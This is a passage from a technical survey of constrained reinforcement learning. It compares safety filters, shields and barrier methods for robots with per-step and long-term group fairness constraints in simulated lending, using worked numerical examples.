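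Recovery RL switches to a second policy when the predicted long-term risk is too high. Feasible actor-critic is a Lagrangian method with a separate penalty rate for each state. Zhang and colleagues' unrolling safety layer combines the two approaches. It trains the policy with a fixed penalty for predicted long-term cost, then adjusts each action in up to 20 small steps to reduce that cost. On the running task, the robot broke the speed limit in 38.87% of steps with the adjustment alone, 5.05% with the penalty alone and 0.63% with both. The adjustment probably works better when the policy's proposed action is already nearly safe.

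This was a hard test for the original safety layer. Zhang and colleagues used a cost of 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, so the cost stayed at 0 as the agent approached danger. Dalal and colleagues had used distances to walls, which change smoothly. The results therefore show only how the layer performs without a carefully designed risk signal.

The strongest recent results come from a method that does use a model. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) first trains a backup policy to bring the machine quickly and safely into a small region where a simple controller is certain to keep it. Before each action, a filter simulates the backup policy and allows only actions from which it can still reach that region safely. This avoids computing the whole invariant set, which would be impractical on a grid for a quadrotor with a ten-dimensional state.

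In the main test, the quadrotor had to follow a vertical loop that reached 3.5 metres, but the constraint set a ceiling of 3 metres, so following the loop exactly would break it. Each method was trained ten times, and each resulting policy was tested on 1,000 episodes.

| Method | Safe episodes | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|
| Low penalty for violations | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| High penalty for violations | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
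| Lagrangian | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Barrier function | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Hand-designed backup policy | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Learned backup policy | 100% | 0.59 m |

A filter can therefore improve both safety and performance if it leaves the policy enough freedom to act. The barrier function performed poorly because its filter could adjust only the quadrotor's thrust, not its rotation. The high penalty came close to perfect safety without a filter, but it provides no guarantee. Yun and colleagues prove safety for every episode that starts in the region from which the backup policy can recover. Their proof requires exact knowledge of how the machine moves, and the tests took place in simulation.

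When the filter has to be learned, violations become rarer but don't disappear. *RECREG* (2026) tested a shield with a recovery policy on the Atari game Seaquest, under two safety rules. An ordinary learning algorithm had a violation rate of 5.30 per 10,000 under the first rule and 17.9 under the second. The shield reduced these rates to 4.43 and 2.52. It also raised the average score from 2,440 to 3,140 under the first rule and 2,700 under the second. CPO and a Lagrangian method scored below 550 under both rules, and had violation rates between 16.8 and 25.6 per 10,000.

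A policy can earn a high reward by ignoring the constraint. *CAPSULE* (2026) tested a filter with a learned model on a simulated hopping robot. The filter had the fewest violations of the methods compared, while a Lagrangian method earned more reward but had the most violations. Final results can also omit violations that occurred during training. On *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark with limits on total cost, the method with the highest average learning efficiency also exceeded the limit most during training on seven of eight tasks.

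### When the model is wrong

An inaccurate model can make a filter block safe actions and allow unsafe ones. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies prediction error as the main factor in how well its filter works. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the filter reduced the share of unsafe steps from 23% to zero with almost no change in reward.

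The model has to be accurate for the actions the filter might choose, including ones the policy rarely takes, so low average error on the training data isn't enough. Dalal and colleagues found that their model predicted risk more accurately when they collected data by repeating one random action throughout each episode, but the resulting safety layer worked less well than one trained on more varied actions.

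A shield has a similar weakness, because its guarantee holds only if the environment behaves as the model allows. The game used to compute the shield counts any other behaviour as a win for the controller, so the designer has to include every behaviour that could matter in the model.

Small errors are especially dangerous for filters that choose the nearest safe action, because that action usually lies exactly on the limit. In the example with one motor, the corrected action of 0.5 has a predicted risk of 1.5, so any underestimate of the risk leads to a violation. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests choosing an action slightly inside the safe set. In its benchmarks, replacing an unsafe action with a safe one other than the nearest also worked better.

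### When no action is admissible

Sometimes no available action satisfies the filter's condition. Suppose the predicted risk in the same example is 2.1 + 2a. The limit of 1.5 then requires an action of −0.3 or less. If the motor can't go below −0.2, the filter has no solution.

Cheng and colleagues let their filter relax the barrier inequality by an amount e, at a very high penalty, so that it relaxes the condition as little as possible:

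h(s′) ≥ (1 − η) h(s) − e

If e never exceeds a maximum e_max, h can't fall below −e_max/η. With e_max = 0.1 and η = 0.2, the agent can leave the safe set, but h can't fall below −0.5. This bound is useful only if the designer knows e_max and can accept that much violation.

Other methods prepare an alternative action. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the filter searches for a safe action close to the proposed one and switches to a learned fallback policy if it finds none. The fallback policy helps only if it can still avoid the danger. Yun and colleagues' filter avoids this problem because the backup policy's action is always admissible, provided the machine starts in the recoverable region and their model is correct.

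### When the policy works only with its filter

A filter can hide mistakes from the learning algorithm. In the example with one motor, proposals of 0.7, 1 and 3 all become 0.5 and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing and shows that it removes information from the gradients used in training. A common remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, so that a proposal of 3 is penalized more than one of 0.7.

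A policy trained with a safety filter may be dangerous without it. When Yun and colleagues removed the filter from their trained quadrotor policy, the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to zero. When they instead added a filter only after training, every episode was safe, but tracking was 41–45% worse than when they trained the policy with the filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) notes that a policy trained without regard to its filter may keep proposing unsafe actions.

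One solution is to use the same filter during and after training, as in *Turning Safety into Competence* and *FAITH* (2026). The policy then learns to work with the filter's corrections, and its reward needs no safety penalty. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that this training need not reduce the best reward possible under the constraint. But a filter that blocks too many safe actions still reduces it. For example, the quadrotor made larger errors with the hand-designed backup policy.

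The alternative is to train the policy until it no longer needs the filter. Cheng and colleagues build earlier corrections into the policy at each update, and by the end of training on the pendulum, their filter no longer made corrections. *Learn With Imagination* (2023) keeps the filter on during training but limits the violations that would have occurred without it, and evaluates the policy with the filter off. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and de Sa, 2025) combines a filter during training with a reward for safer actions, and tests the approach on a humanoid robot without a filter at run time.

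Removing the filter also removes its guarantee, so this makes sense mainly when the machine can't run the filter fast enough. Yun and colleagues' quadrotor controller needed only 0.62 milliseconds per decision with the filter included, but it ran on a data-centre graphics processor. If a small onboard computer can run the filter fast enough, a designer can train the policy to be safe on its own and still keep the filter on.

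## Fairness at each step and fairness over all steps

The methods described so far protect a machine and the people near it. A bank that decides on loans every month must instead treat groups of applicants equally. As with safety, designers can limit inequality either at each step or in total over time. But decisions that are equal at every step can still add up to almost the largest possible inequality.

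### Fairness in a single round

Most measures of group fairness compare how often each group receives some benefit. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, write this rate as supply divided by demand. A group's demand D is the number of members who could have received the benefit, and its supply S is the number who did. A round of decisions about blue and red applicants is fair within a tolerance δ if

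|S(blue) / D(blue) − S(red) / D(red)| ≤ δ

Under demographic parity, demand includes all applicants, and supply includes everyone the bank approves. Under equal opportunity, both counts include only applicants who would repay. The same decisions can pass one test and fail the other:

| Group | Applicants | Approved | Would repay | Would repay and approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 100 | 66 | 80 | 60 |
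| Red | 100 | 34 | 40 | 30 |

The bank approves 66% of blue applicants and 34% of red ones, so the gap under demographic parity is 32 percentage points. Among applicants who would repay, it approves 60 of the 80 blue ones and 30 of the 40 red ones. Both rates are 75%, so the gap under equal opportunity is zero.

Neither definition protects individuals. A bank could equalise approval rates by approving the red applicants least likely to repay and rejecting those more likely to repay. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025), which covers simulated hiring and fraud detection, finds that group fairness and individual fairness do not necessarily imply each other.

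Equal opportunity is also hard to measure, because a bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that if the bank uses only the people it approved, both groups have an approval rate of 100% and the gap is always zero. In their lending simulation, three fairness methods that relied on this measurement had true gaps of 0.30 to 0.41, compared with 0.38 for a method that ignored fairness.

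### When decisions change later applicants

A loan affects the borrower's next application. Suppose repaying raises a credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. The score then rises on average only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. If the bank earns 1 from a repaid loan and loses 4 from a default, it profits on average only if that chance is above 80%. A bank that seeks only profit therefore lends to people whose scores should rise. To equalise approval rates, it might have to lend to red applicants with a 50% chance of repaying, whose scores would fall by an average of 25 points.

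Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, analysed a model of this kind and proved that both demographic parity and equal opportunity can make a disadvantaged group's average score rise, stay the same or fall. If defaults are relatively worse for the bank than for borrowers, as in the example, a bank that only maximises profit never makes the average fall. The model covers only one round and assumes that a rejection leaves the applicant's score unchanged, which limits the results. Liu and colleagues also found that fairness criteria do harm in fewer cases if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay.

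In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues extended the lending model to many rounds. They found that equal opportunity at every step did not produce equal rates over the whole simulation (Srinivasan, 2020, *ML-fairness-gym*). Another study from that year found that the same fairness constraint could reduce inequality in one setting and reinforce it in another. According to VentureBeat's *researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms*, the outcome depended on whether approval mainly helped people or mainly weakened their motivation.

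More recent work suggests that a bank can achieve fairness with little loss of profit if it can wait for returns. In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, Jabbari and Wang (2026) require the groups' average scores to end up within a tolerance of each other. They define the price of fairness as the share of its maximum profit that the bank gives up, in the worst case, to meet this requirement. In a single round, the price approaches 100% as the tolerance shrinks to zero, even when the two groups start out almost identical. Over many rounds, it can be close to zero if the bank invests in applicants by lending to everyone whose score is expected to rise. The bank expects to lose money on some of these people at first, but it profits later from their higher scores.

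The proofs need generous assumptions. One theorem requires that the borrowers the policy invests in almost always repay, and the other requires that a loan raise every applicant's expected score, even the lowest. Jabbari and Wang also simulated a million people over 100 steps, with repayment chances that did not meet all of these assumptions. The investment policy narrowed the gap in average scores and earned more than three alternatives, one of which forced the expected gap to zero at every step. Requiring strict equality at each step can thus earn a bank less than reaching equality gradually, at least in this synthetic population. However, a bank can bring average scores together without approving the two groups at equal rates along the way.

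### Requiring fairness at every step

Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, keep the per-step requirement but let the bank plan ahead for reward. Let pₜ(g) be the probability that the bank approves an applicant from group g at step t. With demographic parity and a tolerance of δ, the constraint is

|pₜ(blue) − pₜ(red)| ≤ δ for every t

For equal opportunity, pₜ(g) covers only the applicants who would repay at that step. Ideally, δ is zero.

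Like the limit E[c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ τₜ described earlier, this constraint applies to an average at each step. Because it equalises only the groups' chances, their outcomes can still differ. If 10 blue and 10 red applicants each have an independent 50% chance of approval, the constraint holds exactly, but the two groups receive different numbers of loans 82% of the time.

A stricter version limits the actual gap. Let the state list everyone who applies at step t, and let the action list the bank's decisions. The gap in approval rates is then a number c(sₜ, aₜ), and the requirement becomes

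c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ δ for every t

This is the step-wise safety constraint with τ = δ, so some fairness constraints have exactly that form. It is also easier to satisfy than most safety constraints. A bank can always close the gap in approval rates by approving everyone or no one, although closing it while making a profit is harder. A car, by contrast, can reach a point where no action prevents a crash.

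An older rule for individual steps compares actions instead of groups. In *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016) forbid a learning algorithm to prefer one action over another that has a higher long-term reward. The best policy obeys this rule, but an algorithm that obeys it throughout learning may need time exponential in the number of states to get anywhere near that policy. They give an algorithm that avoids this by following the rule only approximately.

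#### How the bank learns a fair policy

In Deng and colleagues' model, the bank sees an applicant's features, such as a credit score, but not whether the applicant would repay. The model has finitely many states and actions, and the bank may use different rules for the two groups. The algorithm estimates rewards and transition probabilities by counting, and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. It then looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward whose estimated gap stays within a tolerance at every step. The tolerance shrinks as the algorithm collects more data.

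To keep learning about everyone, the algorithm approves each applicant in episode k with a probability of at least k^(−1/3). This minimum is 10% in episode 1,000 and 1% in episode 1,000,000.

Finding the policy is harder than solving the linear program for an ordinary budget. The bank has to treat applicants with the same features alike, whether or not they would repay, and this rule introduces products of unknowns. Such problems are NP-hard in general, so Deng and colleagues used a commercial solver with a limit of 300 seconds per problem.

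They prove that after enough episodes, with high probability, the gap in episode k is at most proportional to k^(−1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. The reward lost compared with the best fair policy shrinks at the same rate. Under this bound, making the gap ten times smaller takes 1,000 times as many episodes. The bound averages the gap over the steps of an episode, although the constraint applies to each step. An average of 0.02 over eight steps would allow a gap of 0.16 at one step and none at the others.

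Two of the assumptions are doubtful for lending. One is that the best fair policy sometimes approves and sometimes rejects applicants with any given features, which excludes a policy of always rejecting the lowest scores. The other is that the training data show who would have repaid, including people the bank rejected. Valdrighi and colleagues consider this information unavailable.

The experiments used credit-score data for Black and non-Hispanic White Americans, grouped into five score levels, with simulated changes in scores over eight steps. Deng and colleagues compared their method with a policy that ignored fairness and with policies that were penalized for the gap. Their method had smaller gaps at a given level of reward. The simulated bank had a strong incentive to discriminate, because a repaid loan from one group earned nine times as much as a repaid loan from the other group at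 the same score. The test therefore shows that the constraint can counteract a large incentive, but not how much difference it would make for a typical bank.

### Adding up the gaps

The simplest way to combine the steps in a constraint over all of them is to add up the gaps in approval rates, counting a gap in favour of red applicants as negative. *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) requires the two groups to have equal expected total rewards. If an approval is worth 1 and a rejection 0, this is the same as requiring the gaps to add up to zero. The paper proves that in some problems no policy can achieve this kind of parity.

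Other researchers add up the squares of the gaps, so a gap in favour of one group can't cancel a later gap in favour of the other.

### Adding up supply and demand first

Xu and colleagues add up the counts before they divide. For a policy π, the expected total supply and demand of group g are

S_g(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ S_g(sₜ, aₜ) ] and D_g(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ D_g(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The group's Long-term Benefit Rate is S_g(π) / D_g(π). The long-term bias is the difference between the highest and lowest rates of any group:

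b(π) = max_g S_g(π) / D_g(π) − min_g S_g(π) / D_g(π)

The bank has to maximise its reward while keeping b(π) ≤ δ. Xu and colleagues argue that safety methods do not apply directly to this constraint. If there is only one step, b(π) is the ordinary gap for a single round.

Their main example has two steps, with demographic parity and no discounting:

| | Blue approved | Red approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
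| Step 1 | 0 of 1 (0%) | 0 of 100 (0%) | 0 |
| Step 2 | 100 of 100 (100%) | 1 of 1 (100%) | 0 |
| Both steps | 100 of 101 (99%) | 1 of 101 (1%) | 99/101, or about 0.98 |

The bank treats both groups identically at each step, but over both steps it approves nearly all blue applicants and almost no red ones. A group's overall approval rate is the average of its rates at each step, weighted by the share of its members who apply at that step. Almost all red applicants applied when the rate was 0%, and almost all blue applicants applied when it was 100%. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, which Srinivasan also uses to explain the result of D'Amour and colleagues. In 2022, Deng and colleagues wrote down the same weighted average for equal opportunity as a possible extension of their work.

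Equal approval rates at every step give equal overall rates if both groups spread their applications over time in the same way, or if the bank's approval rate never changes. Otherwise, the gap between the groups' overall rates can come close to 1.

Decisions can also be unfair at each step but fair over all steps. Suppose the bank approves 10 of 10 blue applicants and 0 of 10 red ones at step 1, then 0 of 10 blue applicants and 10 of 10 red ones at step 2. The gap is as large as possible at both steps, but each group ends up with 10 approvals out of 20. The next table compares the measures on the two cases.

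| Measure | Equal at each step, unequal in total | Unequal at each step, equal in total |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap at any step | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of gaps | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of squared gaps | 0 | 2 |
| Long-term bias | 0.98 | 0 |

The plain sum of gaps detects neither problem. Squaring the gaps fixes the second case but not the first.

### Temporal discrimination

Xu and colleagues object to summed gaps because an approval can affect the sum more at one step than at another, even within the same group. They call this temporal discrimination. In their example, if the bank gives its one red approval to one of the 100 red applicants at step 1 and rejects the red applicant at step 2, it still approves 1 of 101 red applicants. But the gaps are now −0.01 and 1, so their sum rises from 0 to 0.99. The sum changes because one approval raises the red rate by only 0.01 at step 1 but by 1 at step 2.

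A bank that wants a low sum therefore has a reason to approve red applicants when few of them apply. (Xu and colleagues write that it would favour step 1, but by their numbers it would favour step 2.) The long-term bias is 99/101 either way, so it gives the bank no such reason.

This equal treatment depends on γ = 1. With γ = 0.9, an approval at step 2 adds only 0.9 to total supply. If each group receives 10 approvals, the blue rate becomes 10/19 and the red rate 9/19, a gap of about 5 percentage points in favour of the group the bank served first.

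If each group's number of applicants stays constant over time, the undiscounted average of its approval rates at each step equals its overall approval rate. The undiscounted sum of the gaps between the groups' approval rates is then zero exactly when the long-term bias is zero. Temporal discrimination therefore comes from changing demand, which is likely when a bank's earlier decisions affect who applies later.

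In Xu and colleagues' example, whether equal rates at each step are fair depends on why the bank approved nobody at step 1. If it had no money to lend that month, it gave the same treatment to everyone who applied at the same time. If it stopped lending because most of that month's applicants were red, the Long-term Benefit Rate would reveal deliberate discrimination that a check at each step would miss.

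### People turned away today

The best argument for fairness at every step is that later approvals usually go to other people. If the bank lends only to blue applicants at step 1 and only to red ones at step 2, the long-term bias is zero, but the 10 red applicants it rejected at step 1 gain nothing when 10 other red applicants get loans later. The argument is weaker if the same people apply at both steps, because each person gets one loan. Even then, a loan that arrives a year late may not save a failing business.

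The Long-term Benefit Rate also allows unequal runs to offset each other, because it uses expected totals. Suppose a bank tosses a coin once to choose a colour, and from then on lends to every applicant of that colour and to nobody else. If both groups have the same fixed number of applicants, each has a rate of 50%, even though in every possible run one group gets all the loans and the other gets none.

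*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) argues that fairness often needs to be assessed during a process, not only at the end. It considers requirements that hold at all times or at regular intervals. For example, a bank could calculate each group's overall rate so far after each step. If it serves blue applicants in the first step and red applicants in the second, the gap between the groups' rates is 1 after the first step and 0 after the second. The bank would fail if checked after every step but pass if checked after every second step.

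*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes a compromise in which older decisions gradually lose weight. If each step counts half as much as the one after it, the blue rate in this case is 5/15 after two steps and the red rate is 10/15. The later approvals overcorrect for the earlier inequality, leaving red with the higher rate.

Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, in *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, simulate a lending market in which repeated unjust rejections, and the experiences of peers, can lead people to stop applying. This can raise a group's approval rate even if the bank makes no more loans. Suppose a bank approves 20 of 100 red applicants in one year. If 60 of them are too discouraged to apply the next year and the bank again approves 20, the red approval rate rises from 20% to 50%. Xu and colleagues acknowledge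 that their measure considers only the ratio of supply to demand, and suggest that some uses need a separate limit on demand. Approval rates at each step can likewise hide a fall in applications.

A bank could impose both kinds of limit. It could always meet both by approving the same fixed share of each group at every step, but this could be expensive if the quality of applicants changes from month to month. Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* that the tension between fairness at each step and cumulative fairness needed more research.

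## Why the safety methods do not carry over directly

A bank that has to keep its long-term bias below δ faces a constrained reinforcement-learning problem, but Xu and colleagues argue that it can't directly reuse the methods developed for safety. Step-wise methods keep the risk of each state below a threshold, whereas the fairness constraint, they write, "considers all future time steps". Cumulative methods evaluate a total cost with a Bellman equation, which the long-term bias doesn't have. Jabbari and Wang similarly distinguish methods for constrained Markov decision processes, which mostly restrict a cost that depends on the state, from fairness constraints, which equalise statistics across groups.

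Step-wise constraints and the Long-term Benefit Rate differ in how they combine time steps. A step-wise constraint applies a separate condition, c(sₜ) ≤ τ, at every step t, while the Long-term Benefit Rate sums over all the steps before any comparison is made. The phrase about future time steps doesn't explain much by itself, because the step-wise condition also covers all future steps, and the backward recursion for potentially unsafe states accounts for steps up to the end of the episode.

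Xu and colleagues give their argument in a few sentences and don't test it against objections. One can rebuild it as follows:

1. A step-wise method needs a test that a state, or a state and an action, passes or fails by itself.
2. Under a limit on the long-term bias, no such test separates fair behaviour from unfair behaviour.
3. SafeMDP therefore has no safe set to expand, the backward recursion has no unsafe states to start from, and a filter has no way to tell which single action to block.

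A two-month example proves the second premise. Suppose 10 blue and 10 red people apply each month, and the bank can approve either all the blue applicants or all the red ones. If it approves the blue applicants in one month and the red applicants in the other, in either order, both groups have an approval rate of 50%. A rule that constrains each month separately and allows both of these plans must allow "blue only" in either month, so it also allows "blue only" in both months, which has a bias of 1. No such rule can allow exactly the fair policies, even if it differs from month to month.

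Alamdari and colleagues make the same point with vaccines. If country A receives 20,000 doses this month and country B none, nobody can tell from this shipment alone whether the distribution is fair. The shipment may be part of a plan in which A gets the first two shipments and B the next two.

The second premise is not true of every long-term fairness measure. Jabbari and Wang limit the gap between the groups' average credit scores. If the state lists everyone's score, this gap is a function of the current state, so it can serve as the risk c(s) in an ordinary step-wise constraint.

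### Unfairness can be made up later

A car that crashes has broken its safety constraint for good, but a bank can often repair an unfair approval record. Suppose a bank has approved 80 of 100 blue applicants and 20 of 100 red ones, a gap of 60 percentage points. If it approves both groups at the same rate from now on, the gap after n more applicants from each group is 60/(100 + n), which falls to 10 points after 500. If it instead approves every red applicant and no blue ones, the gap falls below 10 points after 46 more applicants from each group.

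*Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes the difference in terms from formal verification. If a safety property is violated, such as a requirement that the bank's record stay within certain limits at every step, the violation shows at some finite time. Whether a liveness property holds, such as a requirement that the record eventually converge to a fair value, can be determined only from the whole infinite run.

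However, the bank may be unable to repair the gap if it has limited time or if later decisions carry less weight. If only 40 more people from each group will apply, the bank can't get the gap below 20/140, or 14 points. Discounting has a similar effect. Suppose one person from each group applies every month, the discount factor is γ = 0.9, and the bank serves only blue applicants for ten months. Those months carry 65% of the discounted demand, so a gap of 30 points remains even if the bank serves only red applicants forever afterwards. By contrast, *Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes for Efficiency with Linear Temporal Logic* (2024) proves that a ratio of long-run averages is prefix-independent, meaning that no finite initial period affects it.

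An unfair record can therefore become impossible to correct, just as a car can get too close to a wall to avoid hitting it. This similarity suggests a way to use the safety methods after all.

### Running totals in the state

The bank could include each group's supply and demand so far in the state, as Sootla and colleagues did with the remaining budget. The final gap then depends only on the final state. Setting c to the gap at the last step and to zero before that, with τ = δ, gives a step-wise constraint. The backward recursion can then find every record from which the bank might no longer be able to finish fairly.

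Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Shields*, built a filter on this principle. The shield watches a classifier's decisions one applicant at a time and overrules some of them so that the gap is within the tolerance at the end of every run. For demographic parity, it needs four counters, which track the applicants and approvals in each group. It works backwards from the end of the run, assigning an infinite penalty to an unfair final record and zero to a fair one. Among the decisions that avoid an unfair record, it then finds those with the lowest total penalty.

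The counters keep this manageable. With 100 applicants, there are 4¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of groups and decisions but only 176,851 possible final records. Computing a shield of this size took about a second. In tests on four datasets about income, criminal reoffending, credit and bank marketing, the unshielded classifiers broke the limit in 44% of cases under demographic parity and 65% under equal opportunity, while the shielded classifiers never broke it. Accuracy usually fell only a little under demographic parity, but it fell by up to about 60% under equal opportunity.

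A filter can therefore screen single decisions for fairness if it keeps a record of the past. For a task with no end, an exact record may need unlimited memory. Alamdari and colleagues prove that finite memory is enough only if the measure of how each group is doing takes finitely many values and a finite-state machine can compute it. A count that can grow forever does not meet these conditions, but a bank with a fixed planning period does not have this problem.

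The larger difficulty is that this constraint limits the gap in each run, whereas the Long-term Benefit Rate is a ratio of expectations over all runs. The bank in the earlier example tosses a coin once to choose which group gets all its loans. Its policy has a long-term bias of zero, but the shield would forbid it because every run is unfair.

The opposite can also happen. Suppose the bank tosses a coin to decide in which of two towns to open a branch:

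| | Blue approved | Red approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1 | 100 of 100 | 1 of 1 | 0 |
| Town 2 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 100 | 0 |
| Average over both | 50 of 50.5 (99%) | 0.5 of 50.5 (1%) | 0.98 |

Every run is perfectly fair, but the long-term bias is 0.98. A limit on each run is therefore neither stricter nor weaker than a limit on the long-term bias. It does guarantee the long-term limit if both groups have the same demand in every run. A gap of at most δ then means that the two groups' supplies differ by at most δ times that demand, and this inequality still holds after averaging over runs.

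The 2024 paper by Cano and colleagues defends limits on individual runs partly because regulators usually assess fairness after a fixed time or at regular intervals. A regulator who audits a bank sees one run, not the average of all the runs that could have happened. The argument is convincing for a single large bank, but it doesn't show that the running totals solve the problem Xu and colleagues posed.

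An exact conversion exists in theory. The new state lists the probability of being in each original state, along with each group's expected supply and demand so far, and an action is a complete decision rule for the next step. Limiting the final gap in expected totals is then equivalent to limiting the long-term bias. But the bank has to know the transition probabilities to update the new state, and a problem with 1,000 states becomes one with a continuous state of more than 1,000 dimensions.

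In one simple setting, the two constraints agree in the long run. When a decision favours the wrong group, the energy shields in the 2026 paper flip it with a probability that depends on the current gap. Suppose a classifier approves 70% of blue applicants and 40% of red ones, and the target gap is zero. The designer sets the shield to flip 3/13 (23%) of such decisions when the gap is zero. This turns 23% of blue approvals into rejections and 23% of red rejections into approvals, so both approval rates settle at 54%. The paper proves that the gap converges to its target almost surely. Because every run reaches the same gap, averaging over runs makes no difference. The proof assumes that the classifier's approval rates are fixed and that applicants don't react to decisions. These assumptions exclude the feedback that makes long-term fairness difficult.

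### A fixed band for every step

A bank can also respect the long-term limit without remembering anything. It chooses a band from ℓ to u, such as 40% to 50%, and keeps each group's approval rate inside the band at every step:

ℓ D_g(s, a) ≤ S_g(s, a) ≤ u D_g(s, a) for every group g

Multiplying by γᵗ, adding up the steps and taking the expectation gives

ℓ D_g(π) ≤ S_g(π) ≤ u D_g(π)

Dividing by D_g(π), which must be positive, shows that every group's Long-term Benefit Rate is also between ℓ and u. If u − ℓ ≤ δ, the long-term bias is at most δ. *Fairness Shields* contains the same result for rates over successive periods.

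This is a step-wise constraint. Let c(s, a) be the largest value of S_g(s, a) − u D_g(s, a) and ℓ D_g(s, a) − S_g(s, a) across all groups, and set τ = 0. A filter can check each month's decisions without knowing the past or the future. The two-month example showed that no step-wise rule allows exactly the fair policies, but a rule could still allow some of them and no others.

But the band also forbids many fair policies. Suppose 100 people from each group apply in a good month and 100 in a bad month. In each group, 80 would repay in the good month and 20 in the bad one, and the bank can tell who they are. It earns 1 from a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. If it approves exactly those who would repay, both groups have an overall approval rate of 50%, and the bank earns 200. With a band of 40% to 50%, it can approve at most 50 people per group in the good month and must approve at least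 40 in the bad one, 20 of whom default, so it loses 20 in total. Even the best band of that width, 20% to 30%, earns the bank only 100.

Requiring equal rates for both groups every month, which the bank in this example satisfies, isn't enough to prevent bias if the level of those rates can change. In the earlier two-step example, both groups had a rate of 0% at one step and 100% at the next, but the groups applied at different times, so the bias was 99/101.

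One can calculate how much a moving level matters. Suppose the numbers of applicants are fixed and there is no discounting. Let w_g(t) be the share of group g's applicants who apply at step t. If both groups have the approval rate pₜ at step t, the difference between their overall rates is

Σₜ ( w_blue(t) − w_red(t) ) pₜ

If pₜ always stays between ℓ and u, this difference is at most u − ℓ times the share of blue applicants who would have to move to another step to match the timing of the red ones. Suppose the level is 40% in some months and 60% in others. If 70% of blue applicants but 50% of red ones apply in the 60% months, the difference is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. In the two-step example, the level moves by 1 and 99/101 of the blue applicants would have to change steps, which gives the bias of 99/101. A bank can therefore let its approval rate vary widely if both groups apply at similar times.

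The band can also be impossible to satisfy when few people apply. With one applicant from a group, the rate is either 0% or 100%, so no decision falls between 40% and 50%. A band of width 0.1 is sure to contain a possible rate only if at least 10 people from the group apply. The bank can instead approve a lone applicant with a probability of 45%, since the derivation still holds if the band applies to expected supply in each state. It can also apply the band to longer periods.

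The 2024 paper tested shields over ten periods of 50 applicants each. The table shows the share of runs that stayed fair.

| What the shield enforces | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| A small gap within each period | 95.71% | 100% |
| Rates in a fixed band within each period | 83.1% | 56.4% |
| A small gap in the running totals after each period | 100% | 100% |

The fixed band did worst because the shield switches off when a period has too few applicants from one group. Enough people applied in only 43.8% of cases under demographic parity and 4.1% under equal opportunity. Limiting the gap within each period worked well, even though its guarantee requires equal demand from both groups in every period, which never occurred. It probably worked because all the applicants came from the same unchanging population, so the two groups' timing was similar. A bank whose decisions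 affect who applies later can't rely on that similarity.

Some researchers still prefer requirements at each step for their own sake. Valdrighi and colleagues define long-term fairness as a constraint that must hold at every step of a changing system.

### A search over ordinary budgets

Xu and colleagues are right that the long-term bias has no Bellman equation, because a ratio of two totals doesn't split into this step's part and the rest. But the limit on the bias has an equivalent form that uses only totals. The bias is at most δ exactly when some number ρ satisfies

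ρ ≤ S_g(π) / D_g(π) ≤ ρ + δ for every group g

If the bias is at most δ, the lowest group's rate can serve as ρ. Conversely, if all the rates lie between ρ and ρ + δ, the highest and lowest differ by at most δ. As long as demand is positive, multiplying by D_g(π) gives two conditions for each group:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( ρ D_g(sₜ, aₜ) − S_g(sₜ, aₜ) ) ] ≤ 0

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( S_g(sₜ, aₜ) − (ρ + δ) D_g(sₜ, aₜ) ) ] ≤ 0

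For a fixed ρ, these constraints limit expected total costs, so the problem is an ordinary constrained Markov decision process with a budget of zero. Each total has a Bellman equation, and the problem is a linear program of the kind *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* describes. The best fair policy is the best of the solutions for all values of ρ.

For example, let ρ = 0.4 and δ = 0.1, without discounting. The bank approves 8 of 10 blue applicants in the first month and 10 of 30 in the second. The costs for the lower limit are 0.4 × 10 − 8 = −4 and 0.4 × 30 − 10 = 2, and those for the upper limit are 8 − 5 = 3 and 10 − 15 = −5. Both pairs add up to −2, so the blue group meets both limits. Its overall approval rate is 18/40, or 45%, even though its monthly rates of 80% and about 33% are both outside the range of 40% to 50%.

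A budget of zero was a serious obstacle for safety because total violation can't be negative, so no policy could have a margin. The costs here can be negative, so a policy has a margin if every group's rate lies strictly between ρ and ρ + δ, which is possible unless δ is zero.

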